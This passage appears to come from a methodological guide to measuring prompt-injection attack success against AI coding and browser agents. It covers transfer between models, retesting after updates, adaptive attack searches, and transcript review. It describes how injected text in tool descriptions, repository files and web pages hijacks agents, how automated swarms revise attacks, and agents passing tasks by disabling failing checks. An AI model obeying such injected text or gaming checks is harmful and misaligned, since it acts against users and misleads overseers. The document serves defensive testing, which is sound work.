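The invented comparison of A and B already contains a small matrix. Suppose again that the planted instruction worked against both agents on ten of the 60 tasks.

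| Source of the attacks | Also worked on A | Also worked on B |
|---|---|---|
| A (12 successes) | – | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| B (21 successes) | 10 of 21 (48%) | – |

Both cells count the same ten tasks. The percentage for attacks from A is higher only because ten is a larger share of 12 than of 21, so it doesn't show that those attacks are stronger. When two models face the same attacks and share any failures, the one that fails less often will always have the higher transfer rate as the source.

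It is better to compare each cell with the target's overall attack success rate. The instruction worked on B in 35% of all trials, so 83% is 2.4 times B's usual rate. It worked on A in 20% of all trials, and 48% is also 2.4 times that. The two agents share weaknesses, and the overlap is equally strong in both directions. If they had failed together on only four tasks, the transfer rates would be 33% and 19%, almost the same as their usual rates, and success against one agent would not help predict success against the other. A tester who reruns only the successful attacks can't make this comparison, because they don't know how often the unsuccessful ones would work on the target.

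The tester should also fill in the matrix's diagonal by repeating each attack on its own source. Some of these repeats will fail because agents vary between runs. If nine of A's 12 successful attacks work a second time on A, the rerun rate is 75%, and a transfer rate to B of about 75% means the attacks work about as well on B as on A. Without the diagonal, a reader might conclude that a quarter of the attacks had failed to transfer.

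### The 2026 injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of its 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, 18 agents that call tools such as email or shopping services, and eight agents that operate a screen. Participants wrote text for one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply.

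The attack success rate over the 37 scenarios of the two main rounds ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was 2.5% in the coding scenarios and 4.8% in the tool-calling ones. Each rate is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including those by people who were still refining an attack. Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound for attackers with a single turn, though this depends on what the attacker knows. The organisers had asked providers to switch off their filters, and each agent continued a prepared conversation for one turn. The rates therefore describe models in a test harness, and a product such as Claude Code could do better or worse.

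For the transfer matrix, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They then ran each attack once on all 13 models and two others, leaving out the screen-based attacks for models that can't read images. Success rates were far higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model. The rate reached 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B but was only 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

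These overall rates depend heavily on where the attacks came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 of them and Opus 4.5 only 44, so the set mostly measures resistance to attacks that worked on weaker models. Opus 4.5 would have had a rate of 0% if the set had contained only attacks from Qwen3 VL, and more than 10% if it had contained only attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overall rates also include each model's own attacks, meaning those that had already broken it during the competition. About 67 attacks worked on Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of those were its own. Without its own attacks, its rate would be at most about 1.7%.

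The matrix is very asymmetric. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The 276 attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable target in the transfer test, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 (the figure is rounded, so one attack could have worked) and 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the source model, where they had first succeeded. At least half worked again on models in the Claude and GPT families, but even there a large share may have succeeded by chance the first time. A transfer rate of 44% to 81% is therefore close to what one would expect from repeating the attacks on the source model. With only 44 attacks and one run of each, the margins of error are about 12 to 15 percentage points, and the attacks are not fully independent. One participant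 supplied 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### Why attacks from resistant models seem to transfer better

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to overcome strong safety training, and that many models share such weaknesses. That may be right, but the selection of attacks could produce much of the same pattern. The successful attacks on Opus 4.5 come from only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those scenarios may be easy for attackers on any model. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenarios would help separate the two explanations. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next, which may have increased transfer.

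*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry in web agents. It combined 18 ordinary tasks on copies of well-known websites with 35 injection templates and tested all 630 combinations on six models. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Attacks succeeded in 13% of trials on GPT-5 and 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Those that worked on GPT-5 transferred to the other models at an average rate of 82.5%, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

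Every model faced every injection, so one can calculate how many failures they shared. GPT-5 had 80 failures and DeepSeek-R1 had 273, with about 71 in common, or 89% of GPT-5's and 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Each transfer rate is about twice the target model's usual failure rate, so the two models do share weaknesses. The transfer rates differ only because DeepSeek-R1 failed more often. Some of the overlap may also come from the web pages, since buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and worked better than links on the other models too.

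A source model whose attacks transfer widely is not necessarily secure. Attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded only 17% of the time, and attacks from it transferred to other models at an average rate of 70%, about the same as those from Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Maverick completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 83% for Sonnet 3.7, so its low attack success rate may be partly due to incompetence.

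Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most resistant agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. Testers who want attacks that will find failures on many models can do the same. It is much riskier to infer that a strong model is safe because attacks developed on a weak one fail against it, since attacks developed against the strong model itself may still succeed. Attacks from a weak model also sometimes succeed on a strong one. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that attacks that had succeeded on one of three source models inside Claude Code worked 79% to 97% of the time on two other models, whichever source they came from.

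### Swapping the model inside a coding agent

The evidence closest to command-line agents comes from Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QueryIPI*. They studied an attack that places instructions in an external tool's description, meant to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user has asked for. Because automating tests on commercial coding products is difficult, they simulated five products from leaked system prompts and tool lists, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. An automated search then revised the planted text using the results of earlier attempts.

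The revised attacks succeeded in 87% of trials on the simulated agents and 50% on the real products. A simpler, handwritten attack succeeded in 50% and 2% of trials, respectively. Testing on the simulators alone would have correctly shown which attack was stronger but badly overstated the danger from the simpler one. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to undisclosed defences in the products and to other differences between simulation and reality, which an outside tester can't easily separate.

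They also replaced Sonnet 4 with three other models while keeping the simulated harnesses and the planted text the same. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Simulated product | Claude Sonnet 4 (source) | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 95% | 95% | 14% | 23% |
| Copilot | 85% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Cursor | 92% | 61% | 52% | 21% |
| Trae | 89% | 29% | 24% | 2% |
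| Windsurf | 73% | 15% | 13% | 34% |

The average success rate across the three replacement models was 26%, but this average is a poor predictor for any particular product. The success rate of the attack on Copilot fell from 85% to almost nothing, while the attack on Cline was just as successful with GPT-5 as with Sonnet 4. Xie and colleagues think the Copilot attack was fragile because that product's prompt puts all tool descriptions on a single unstructured line, which different models may interpret differently. Reformatting the line and rerunning the attack could test this explanation.

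The search tuned the attacks to Sonnet 4, so the table does not show that Sonnet 4 is the least secure of the four models. If the search had used GPT-5 instead, GPT-5 might well have had the highest rates. For the same reason, the 0% for Copilot with GPT-5 shows only that an attack made for a different model failed. A customer who switched models because of that figure might still be vulnerable to other attack texts.

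### Old and new releases of the same product

When a vendor updates a coding agent, the harness and the model often change together. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025; the revised version includes models from 2026) separated the two changes for several products by running old models in both an old and a new release, then new models in the new release. The attack again came through an external tool that the user had connected, and it succeeded if the agent ran the attacker's command. Each figure below comes from at most ten attempts with the study's strongest attack.

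| Product | Old release, Sonnet 4.5 | New release, Sonnet 4.5 | New release, Sonnet 4.6 | New release, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | Not available |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In Claude Code and Cursor, the new release stopped most or all of the attacks with the model unchanged. In Cline and Windsurf, the new release made no detectable difference, but replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero. Choosing Gemini 3.1 Pro instead would have brought no improvement in either product.

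Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement in Claude Code and Cursor to a change in how these products present external tools. The new releases show the model only the tools' names at first, so the planted description never reaches it. The researchers call this separation the decisive layer of defence and consider the model's own training insufficient. The results for Gemini support that view, but those for Sonnet 4.6 don't, because it resisted this attack even in products without the redesign.

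The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. With no successes in ten independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still about 26%. The attempts tested only this route to the model, not others such as instructions in a repository file.

In the competition, the same 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had been chosen for having broken it, while none had been chosen for having broken Gemini 3 Pro. But this can't account for most of the gap. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the remaining attacks would still have succeeded against it.

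Gemini 3 Pro therefore resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor did. It was not in the competition, so it is unknown what participants could have achieved by working on it directly. Better resistance to one collection of attacks may not carry over to another, since the attack in the Cline and Windsurf tests worked every time on the still newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What may be claimed about an untested successor

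A rate measured on one version is not an estimate for the next. In these studies, some version changes removed a vulnerability completely and others had no effect, and a reader could not have predicted which from the old score. Greater capability does not reliably predict the attack success rate either. Across the competition's models, scores on a test of scientific knowledge correlated only weakly with that rate (−0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

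An attack that works on one model is a reason to test related models and later versions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that, in an earlier competition with 22 models, models from the same provider tended to have similar weaknesses. Attacks collected in that competition also worked on two models that had not taken part, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. An attack that worked on the previous version is therefore a sensible first test for the new one, and a vendor who says the problem is gone should be able to show the results of rerunning the attack.

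Before such a rerun, the tester in the invented example could write: "The 20% rate applies to agent A, version 3.1, in June. Version 3.2 uses a newer model. We have not tested it and give no estimate for it." If any old attack then works on version 3.2, the tester can report that the new version is vulnerable to it. If they all fail, the tester can report that the new version resisted the old attacks, along with the number of trials and an upper limit on the attacks' success rate. Claiming that the new version is secure would require at least a search for new attacks.

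A fair comparison requires running all 60 tasks on the new version and, if the vendor still offers it, on the old version in the same period. Rerunning only the 12 attacks that worked on A would save time but almost guarantee an apparent improvement. Even an unchanged agent would probably resist a few of them on the second attempt, just as many of the competition's attacks failed when repeated on their own source model. The tester would also miss any new vulnerabilities on the other 48 tasks. Similarly, a successor's pass rate will look better if the tester reruns only the tasks that its predecessor failed.

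### When to retest

A fixed schedule is less useful than a list of changes that make the old result doubtful. The following is a reasonable minimum.

| What has changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The model | All tasks and attacks, plus new attacks developed on the new model |
| The harness release, with the same model | All attacks, and enough tasks to notice a large change in the pass rate |
| The default settings or permissions | The security trials, in the new default mode |
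| A published attack on this product or a close relative | That attack, and variants of it |
| Nothing announced, but routine checks give different results | The routine checks, then the full test if the difference persists |

After a harness update, all the attacks need to be rerun, but only some of the tasks. This is because old and new releases of Claude Code differed far more in Xie and colleagues' attack tests than in Liu and Han's repair tests.

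Harness releases can come out faster than anyone can publish tests of them. The "new" Claude Code release in Xie and colleagues' study was version 2.1.138, and by version 2.1.283 Anthropic had changed the default permission mode for some users. Most teams can't realistically retest every release in full, but they can keep using the version they tested, turn off automatic updates and read the release notes before moving to a later one. If a test runs for several days, testers should record the version with each trial, since an update partway through would otherwise combine results from two versions in one score. Sometimes a retest isn't possible. Xie and colleagues could not test the new release of Copilot because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions in April 2026.

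### Silent changes by the provider

Even when testers keep the harness version fixed, the provider can change filters, hidden system messages and rerouting rules on its servers without issuing a new version number. Some providers offer dated model versions, which testers should use when they can. A dated version makes a change of model less likely, but the provider may still change the filters or other software around the model.

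Repeating a small set of trials every week can reveal some of these changes. The tester picks tasks and attacks whose outcomes were very stable in the original test, including some attacks that always worked and some that never did, because a change in a stable outcome is unlikely to be chance. Suppose there are ten trials, each with a 95% chance of repeating its earlier outcome. If nothing had changed, three or more would differ in about 1% of weeks, so an alarm set at three would be false about once in 20 months. After an alarm, the tester repeats the trials before drawing any conclusion.

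If the alarm persists, the cause could still be on the tester's side, such as an expired software package in the test container. Running the same trials with an open-weight model on the tester's own hardware helps rule this out. That model's weights can't change without the tester's knowledge, so if its results also shift, the environment is the more likely cause. If only the commercial agent's results shift, the provider has probably changed something, though the tester can't tell from these trials whether it was the model, a filter or the server load.

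Routine trials detect only changes that affect those ten outcomes. A provider could weaken a defence against some other attack without altering any of them, so a year of weekly checks with no change doesn't show that last year's attack success rate still holds. The report should give the dates of the original trials and the date of the latest routine check separately.

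## Carrying results over to other attackers

Agent A may stay the same while the people attacking it change. The 20% attack success rate in the invented test applies to an attacker who gets one attempt per task and cannot see the agent's responses. It is a poor guide to how often someone would succeed if they could watch A resist and then try again.

### Describing the attacker

A security report should describe the attacker as carefully as it describes the agent. The last column gives details of the invented test.

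| Item | What the report should state | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome that counts as success | A file of dummy passwords reaches the tester's server |
| Access | What the attacker can write to or change | The project's contributor guide |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the agent and its defences | The product's public documentation, but not the permission mode |
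| Feedback | What the attacker learns from a failed attempt | Nothing |
| Attempts | How many per task, and what a failure costs | One |
| Skill | Who or what writes the attacks | One security engineer |
| Budget | Time, money and computing power | Two working days |

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. It reports a contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. Participants knew how the assistant found emails, what counted as success and which defences it used. They did not know its system prompt or the exact names of its tools, and they never saw the model's output. After each attempt they learned which parts of the goal they had met, and failures carried no penalty. The results therefore describe well-informed attackers who can retry without penalty but have only a partial view of the target.

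An attacker's access can greatly affect how often attacks on command-line agents succeed. *CARI* (2026) tested attackers who control the messages returned to a coding agent while it runs programs. On average, the attacks succeeded 93.7% of the time against three general-purpose models and 96.5% against two models specialised in code. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested attackers who plant instructions in a repository's files. Success rates ranged from 2.6% to 51.3% across Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code. The two studies used different agents and goals, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of better access. Readers still need to know what the attacker could access to interpret either set of figures.

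Some test conditions, such as the wording of the user's request, are outside the attacker's control. In *Beyond the Payload*, attacks on Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded 17.5% of the time when the user asked tersely for help setting up a project, and 37.5% when the request was vague and full of typos. The percentages imply about 40 trials each, so part of that gap could be chance. Testers should still publish the wording of the user's request along with the description of the attacker.

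### From static to adaptive attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a static attacker as one who writes the injection before the agent starts work and never queries the target. An adaptive attacker watches what the agent does and revises the text, which can change a result greatly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences with text that a language model kept revising, and success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues recount in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

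The largest recent comparison, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested browser agents using seven models on 1,024 tasks. The injections came mostly from live websites. When one failed, a language model analysed the agent's actions to find out why, and another rewrote the injection. The attacker could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. This search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model, and the search raised that range to 30.66% to 95.41%.

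That rise combines two advantages, because the first figure comes from one attempt and the second from up to 64. The last column of the table estimates how much repetition alone could have achieved, as the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts with the original injection. This estimate is an upper bound, because the true figure is lower if some tasks are easier to attack than others.

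| Model | Original injection, one attempt | Up to 64 attempts with revision | Ceiling for 64 attempts without revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |

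For the first three models, revision must have accounted for much of the rise. GPT-5.5's one-attempt rate is based on only five successes, but even at the top of its 95% interval the ceiling would be 52%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, repetition could explain nearly the whole rise. Testers can settle the question by running the unrevised injection the same number of times as a control.

Revising the injections also changed how the models ranked. Kimi K2 was among the three hardest models to attack with the original injections but the easiest to attack with the revised ones. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 about four times as often as against GPT-5.5, but the revised ones succeeded less than half as often. Someone who chose a model by its resistance to fixed attacks could easily have picked one that was more vulnerable to revised attacks.

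Success rates also depended on the attacker's goal. Revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks when the attacker only wanted to alter the agent's answer, and on 7.90% when the attacker wanted the agent to change something in the application. Attacks on command-line agents often aim to make the agent change something, so the overall rate would be a poor guide to their success even if browser results carried over.

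He and colleagues found a smaller rise. They tested seven defences on tool-calling agents built on small open-weight models, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each defence. Averaged across defences, this rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on a Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model. The static and adaptive rates are not directly comparable. The static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from 40, which the researchers picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them.

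*IterInject* (2026) compares attacks on Claude Code, a command-line agent, in a small test with nine attack goals. A plain instruction achieved one goal, and so did an instruction that a language model had disguised once without feedback. The full method, which kept revising the text in response to Claude Code's behaviour, achieved five. These were all three goals that involved only leaking information and two of the three that involved running something temporary. It achieved none of the three that involved making lasting changes to files.

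Nine goals is a very small sample. An exact paired test gives p = 0.125 if the five successes include the one goal that the static attack achieved. The direction of the effect matches Xie and colleagues' attacks on commercial coding products, where revised text did much better than a simpler handwritten attack. It is reasonable to expect revision to help against command-line agents too, but these tests are too small and too different to show how much.

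### Stronger attackers and larger budgets

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the targets the same and changed the attacker. In each of their 100 scenarios, an agent handles a request with ordinary tools, and the attacker controls part of what the last tool returns. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is a particular tool call, unrelated to the request, with almost exactly the right details.

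A swarm of 16 AI agents searches for text that achieves this. The agents work in eight teams, each with its own suggested strategy. They share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent may test 20 candidates per scenario, for a total of 320. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 320 attempts |
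|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

Attack success rates against Gemini 4 Argon on the same scenarios were 0%, 13% or 34%, depending on the attacker. (Another table in the paper gives 0.9% instead of 0% for the Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker.) A tester who had only one of the weaker attackers could have reported no successes in 100 scenarios, with a 95% upper limit of 3.0%, which would have been valid for that attacker but far too low for the strongest one.

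Feedback and experience also helped the swarm. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, being able to read the target's reasoning raised its success rate within 150 attempts from 27% to 39%. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it had no strategies to start from, and in 95% when it could save strategies that had worked and reuse them in later scenarios. A test that makes the attacker start afresh on every task may therefore understate what a persistent attacker can do. But if the attacker carries lessons forward, the scenarios are no longer independent trials, and their order may affect the result.

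These scenarios differ considerably from an attack on a command-line agent, because the target only had to make one harmless but irrelevant tool call. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model ignores instructions in tool output even when they seem harmless. They also switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how often Gemini 4 Argon would send a password file to an attacker.

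Kurakin and colleagues also suggest that models that are better at exploiting software flaws are also better attackers. Their evidence is thin because it depends largely on one model. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.4% on a test of exploiting software flaws and succeeded most often against the copy of itself. The other four attackers scored from 22.3% to 54.4% on the test, yet none succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in more than 3.3% of scenarios.

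A report on an automated attack should name the attacking model and its version. Once attackers can use a stronger model, the old result may understate the danger even if the agent under test hasn't changed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts. If every scenario carries the same 2% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one scenario succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. Now suppose that half the scenarios are immune and the attack succeeds in 4% of attempts on the other half. The average is still 2%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each scenario succeeds at least once in 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^100), or 49%, of scenarios.

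The same 2% average can lead to very different results, depending on how the risk is spread over the scenarios:

| How the 2% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance in every scenario | 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 4% chance in half the scenarios, none in the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 20% chance in a tenth of the scenarios, none in the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
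| Certain success in 2% of scenarios, none in the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 5's results in *BrowseSafe++* show that such differences occur. If all 1,024 tasks had carried the same 2.05% chance of success per attempt, plain repetition would have succeeded on about 73% of them. The search succeeded on only 30.66%, even with revision, so the weakness was probably concentrated in a minority of tasks.

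Testers should therefore report the number of attempts and successes for each scenario, as well as the average. Readers can then estimate the result for a more persistent attacker and see where the agent is weakest. The worst scenario matters more than the average when an attacker can choose which one to use.

Identifying an immune scenario takes many attempts, because an attack must fail 74 times in a row to bring the 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate below 4%. Few teams can run that many attempts for every scenario, but publishing the raw counts at least lets others add their own trials.

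The average success rate is enough to estimate how many victims an attacker will get by planting a single text in a popular project. If 1,000 agents each read the text once, and their tasks resemble the tested scenarios, the attacker can expect about 20 victims under any row of the table. Command-line agents may face this kind of attack more often than a long campaign against one company, because many of them read the same public code.

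Attackers may also have to stop once somebody notices them. Testers can estimate the effect of this if they record alerts, as *Beyond the Payload* does. When the user asked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to set up a project, attacks succeeded in 5.6% of trials and the agent raised an alert in 38.9%. If the first alert ends the campaign and no attempt both succeeds and raises an alert, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the first alert is 5.6 / (5.6 + 38.9), or about 13%, even with unlimited attempts. With a vaguer request from the user, the success rate was almost the same but the alert rate fell to 13.5%, which raises that chance to about 29%. These are rough figures from a few dozen trials, and a real user might ignore the alert.

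None of these formulas describes an adaptive attacker, whose tenth attempt depends on the previous nine. For adaptive tests, it is better to publish the measured share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within, say, 1, 10, 50 and 100 attempts.

### Does a generous test give an upper bound?

Testers sometimes give the attacker unusually good conditions and then treat the result as an upper bound on the real danger, as Dziemian and colleagues did for single-turn attackers. It is true that a less restricted attacker can do anything a more restricted one can, so the best possible attack under those conditions is at least as good as the best possible attack under realistic ones.

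A test, however, measures only the attacks that its attackers found. Neither the measured success rate nor a real attacker's can exceed that of the best possible attack, but either could be higher than the other. Kurakin and colleagues gave all their attackers generous conditions, including many attempts and a target without outside defences, yet the weaker attackers found essentially nothing against Gemini 4 Argon. A real attacker with a better model could exceed their "upper bound" even under worse conditions.

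A test that is generous to attackers in some respects may be strict in others, which is easy to miss. Participants in *LLMail-Inject*, for example, knew which defences they faced but could not see the model's output. A test may also omit whole classes of attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across several sessions, or for attacks that wait for a trigger planted in the model's training. One person classified all the papers, so individual entries may be wrong, but the lack of multi-session benchmarks matters for any agent that keeps notes between sessions. A single-session test gives no upper bound on how often an attack could succeed by corrupting those notes in one session and taking effect in a later one.

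Test conditions that favour the attacker can also overstate the danger. With the model GLM-5.3 as the attacker, Kurakin and colleagues' swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 89% of their scenarios. In a separate experiment with Google's outside defences switched on, the same attacking model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios (7.5%) within 25 attempts. The second experiment also had different goals and a much smaller budget, so the difference can't be attributed to the defences alone. Still, a company that took the 89% as its own exposure could greatly overestimate its risk.

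Upper bounds are easier to defend when the claim is narrow. If testers switch off a filter and replay a fixed set of attack texts, the result is a reasonable upper bound for the same texts with the filter on, since adding a filter will rarely help an attack. A firm restriction can support a much broader claim. If the machine has no route to outside servers, no text in the contributor guide can make agent A send a file to one, as long as the attacker can't change the network rules. Testers can support this claim by checking the network rules, and more attack trials add little.

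### When the search finds nothing

A failed attack search can mean that the agent is hard to attack or that the search was poor. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its training method lowered the success rate of static attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. The researchers then tried an adaptive method that learns from a reward for successful attacks, but for most combinations of model and defence the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the method had nothing to learn from.

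They write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limit their claims to static attacks, rather than presenting this as a strong result for their defence. They are right to do so, because a search of this kind would produce the same row of zeros whether the defence was perfect or would fail as soon as the search found its first success.

Partial credit helps an attacker's search by distinguishing near misses from complete failures, and it shows readers of the results the same distinction. Kurakin and colleagues' scoring gives a candidate 40% of the marks if the target calls the right tool, and the rest according to how closely the details match. In *IterInject*, the search achieved none of the three goals that involved lasting changes to files. But it moved all three from "ignored" or "detected" to partial success, which is a reason to expect that a longer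 search might succeed.

The search also needs a positive control, as a static test does. He and colleagues' study nearly has one. Against their own defence, six adaptive attack methods had average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models, which works out at 7 and 9 successes, each out of 240 attacked cases. Adaptive attacks had reached 50% against some of the other defences, so the methods could work. This is much better evidence than a search whose reward stayed at zero, but it covers only those six methods, with their budgets, on the same 40 cases per model.

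A tester whose search fails can report it like this: "Using attacker model X, with pass-or-fail feedback and up to 64 attempts per task, we found no successful attack on agent A in 60 tasks. The same search succeeded against agent C on 41 of the 60." The second sentence shows that the search can find successful attacks. "Agent A is robust to adaptive attacks" would claim far more, because it covers attackers and methods the tester never tried.

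### The case for static tests

Static tests remain useful because they are quick to run. If a trial takes ten minutes, one fixed attack on each of 60 tasks takes one machine ten hours. A search with 64 attempts per task could take almost 27 days and would add the cost of running the attacking model. A company can repeat the static test after every update but could hardly repeat the search that often.

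Tests that use a fixed set of texts are also easier for others to repeat. Kurakin and colleagues report that researchers can rerun almost none of the published adaptive attackers on new models, because their creators have withheld the code or the attacking models to prevent misuse. The one reproducible open-source attacker they found succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios. With a fixed set, two laboratories can run the same test a year apart, and two agents can face the same attacks on the same tasks. In an adaptive test, each agent faces different texts, and one may do better only because the search happened to find weaker attacks against it.

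Static attack sets become outdated. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Developers can also train a model to resist the published texts without making it much harder to attack in other ways.

Replaying attacks from an adaptive campaign is a good compromise. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept the texts that people had written and revised during their contest, and later ran them against other models. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, although attack success rates for models like these had been below 5% on older benchmarks. Against a simplified coding agent, the attacks succeeded 37% of the time. Such a set is as repeatable as any other static test, but it contains a much wider range of human ideas.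 It will also become outdated, so its owners should add new attacks and number each version.

For agent A, the company could run a fixed set of attacks on every release and pay for one adaptive search on the version it intends to install. The report should give the two results on separate lines, each with its own description of the attacker. If any fixed attack succeeds, the company can start fixing the problem without waiting for the search.

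## Reading the logs, and what outside access leaves unseen

Most pass rates and attack success rates come from automatic checks of the machine's final state. These checks don't show whether an agent that failed lacked the skill, refused, ran out of time or faced a broken task. Testers therefore need to read transcripts, the step-by-step logs of single trials, before they trust a score.

### Choosing what to read

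In a test of 60 trials, one person can read every transcript. In a larger test, the tester should read random samples of both passes and failures to estimate how common each problem is. If 60 randomly chosen passes contain no shortcut, up to about 5% of all passes could still contain one, by the same calculation as for 60 clean attack trials.

The tester should then read a separate batch of transcripts that look odd. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests trials that stopped close to a limit, passes that took suspiciously few steps, and tasks with mixed results across attempts. This batch is good for finding problems but can't show how common they are.

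Simple counts, such as the number of messages, can help find unusual transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* ran nine models on 71 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of a refusal, which it typically typed into the tool for submitting answers. The pass rate counted all of these trials as failed hacking attempts, although the model had not engaged with the task.

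### How a review can change the score

Suppose agent A attempts the 60 repair tasks with no attack and passes 33 (55%). Someone then reads all 60 transcripts and records the main cause of each result.

| Cause | What the transcript shows | Trials | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pass | A repaired the fault | 31 | Pass |
| Shortcut | A passed without repairing the fault, for example by disabling the check that failed | 2 | Failure |
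| Ability | A worked on the task with working tools and got it wrong | 9 | Failure |
| Refusal | A declined, or stopped trying | 4 | Failure, with the number stated |
| Broken task | The check rejected a correct repair, or contradicted the instructions | 8 | Remove the task |
| Limit reached | The trial hit the cap on tokens, steps or time | 2 | Failure, with the cap stated |
| Infrastructure | The testing system crashed | 4 | Rerun the trial |

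Counting the two shortcuts as failures leaves 31 passes, and removing the broken tasks leaves 52 tasks. The tester reruns the four crashed trials, and A passes three of them. The corrected pass rate is 34 of 52, or 65%.

If the tester had read only the failures, the two shortcuts would still count as passes, and the rate would be 36 of 52, or 69%. Reading only the failures can raise a score but not lower it, so a vendor reviewing its own product has an incentive not to read the passes.

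The 10-point correction is smaller than the margin of error on 60 trials, which is about 13 points. But that margin covers only sampling error, and a thousand trials on tasks with the same faults would have been just as misleading.

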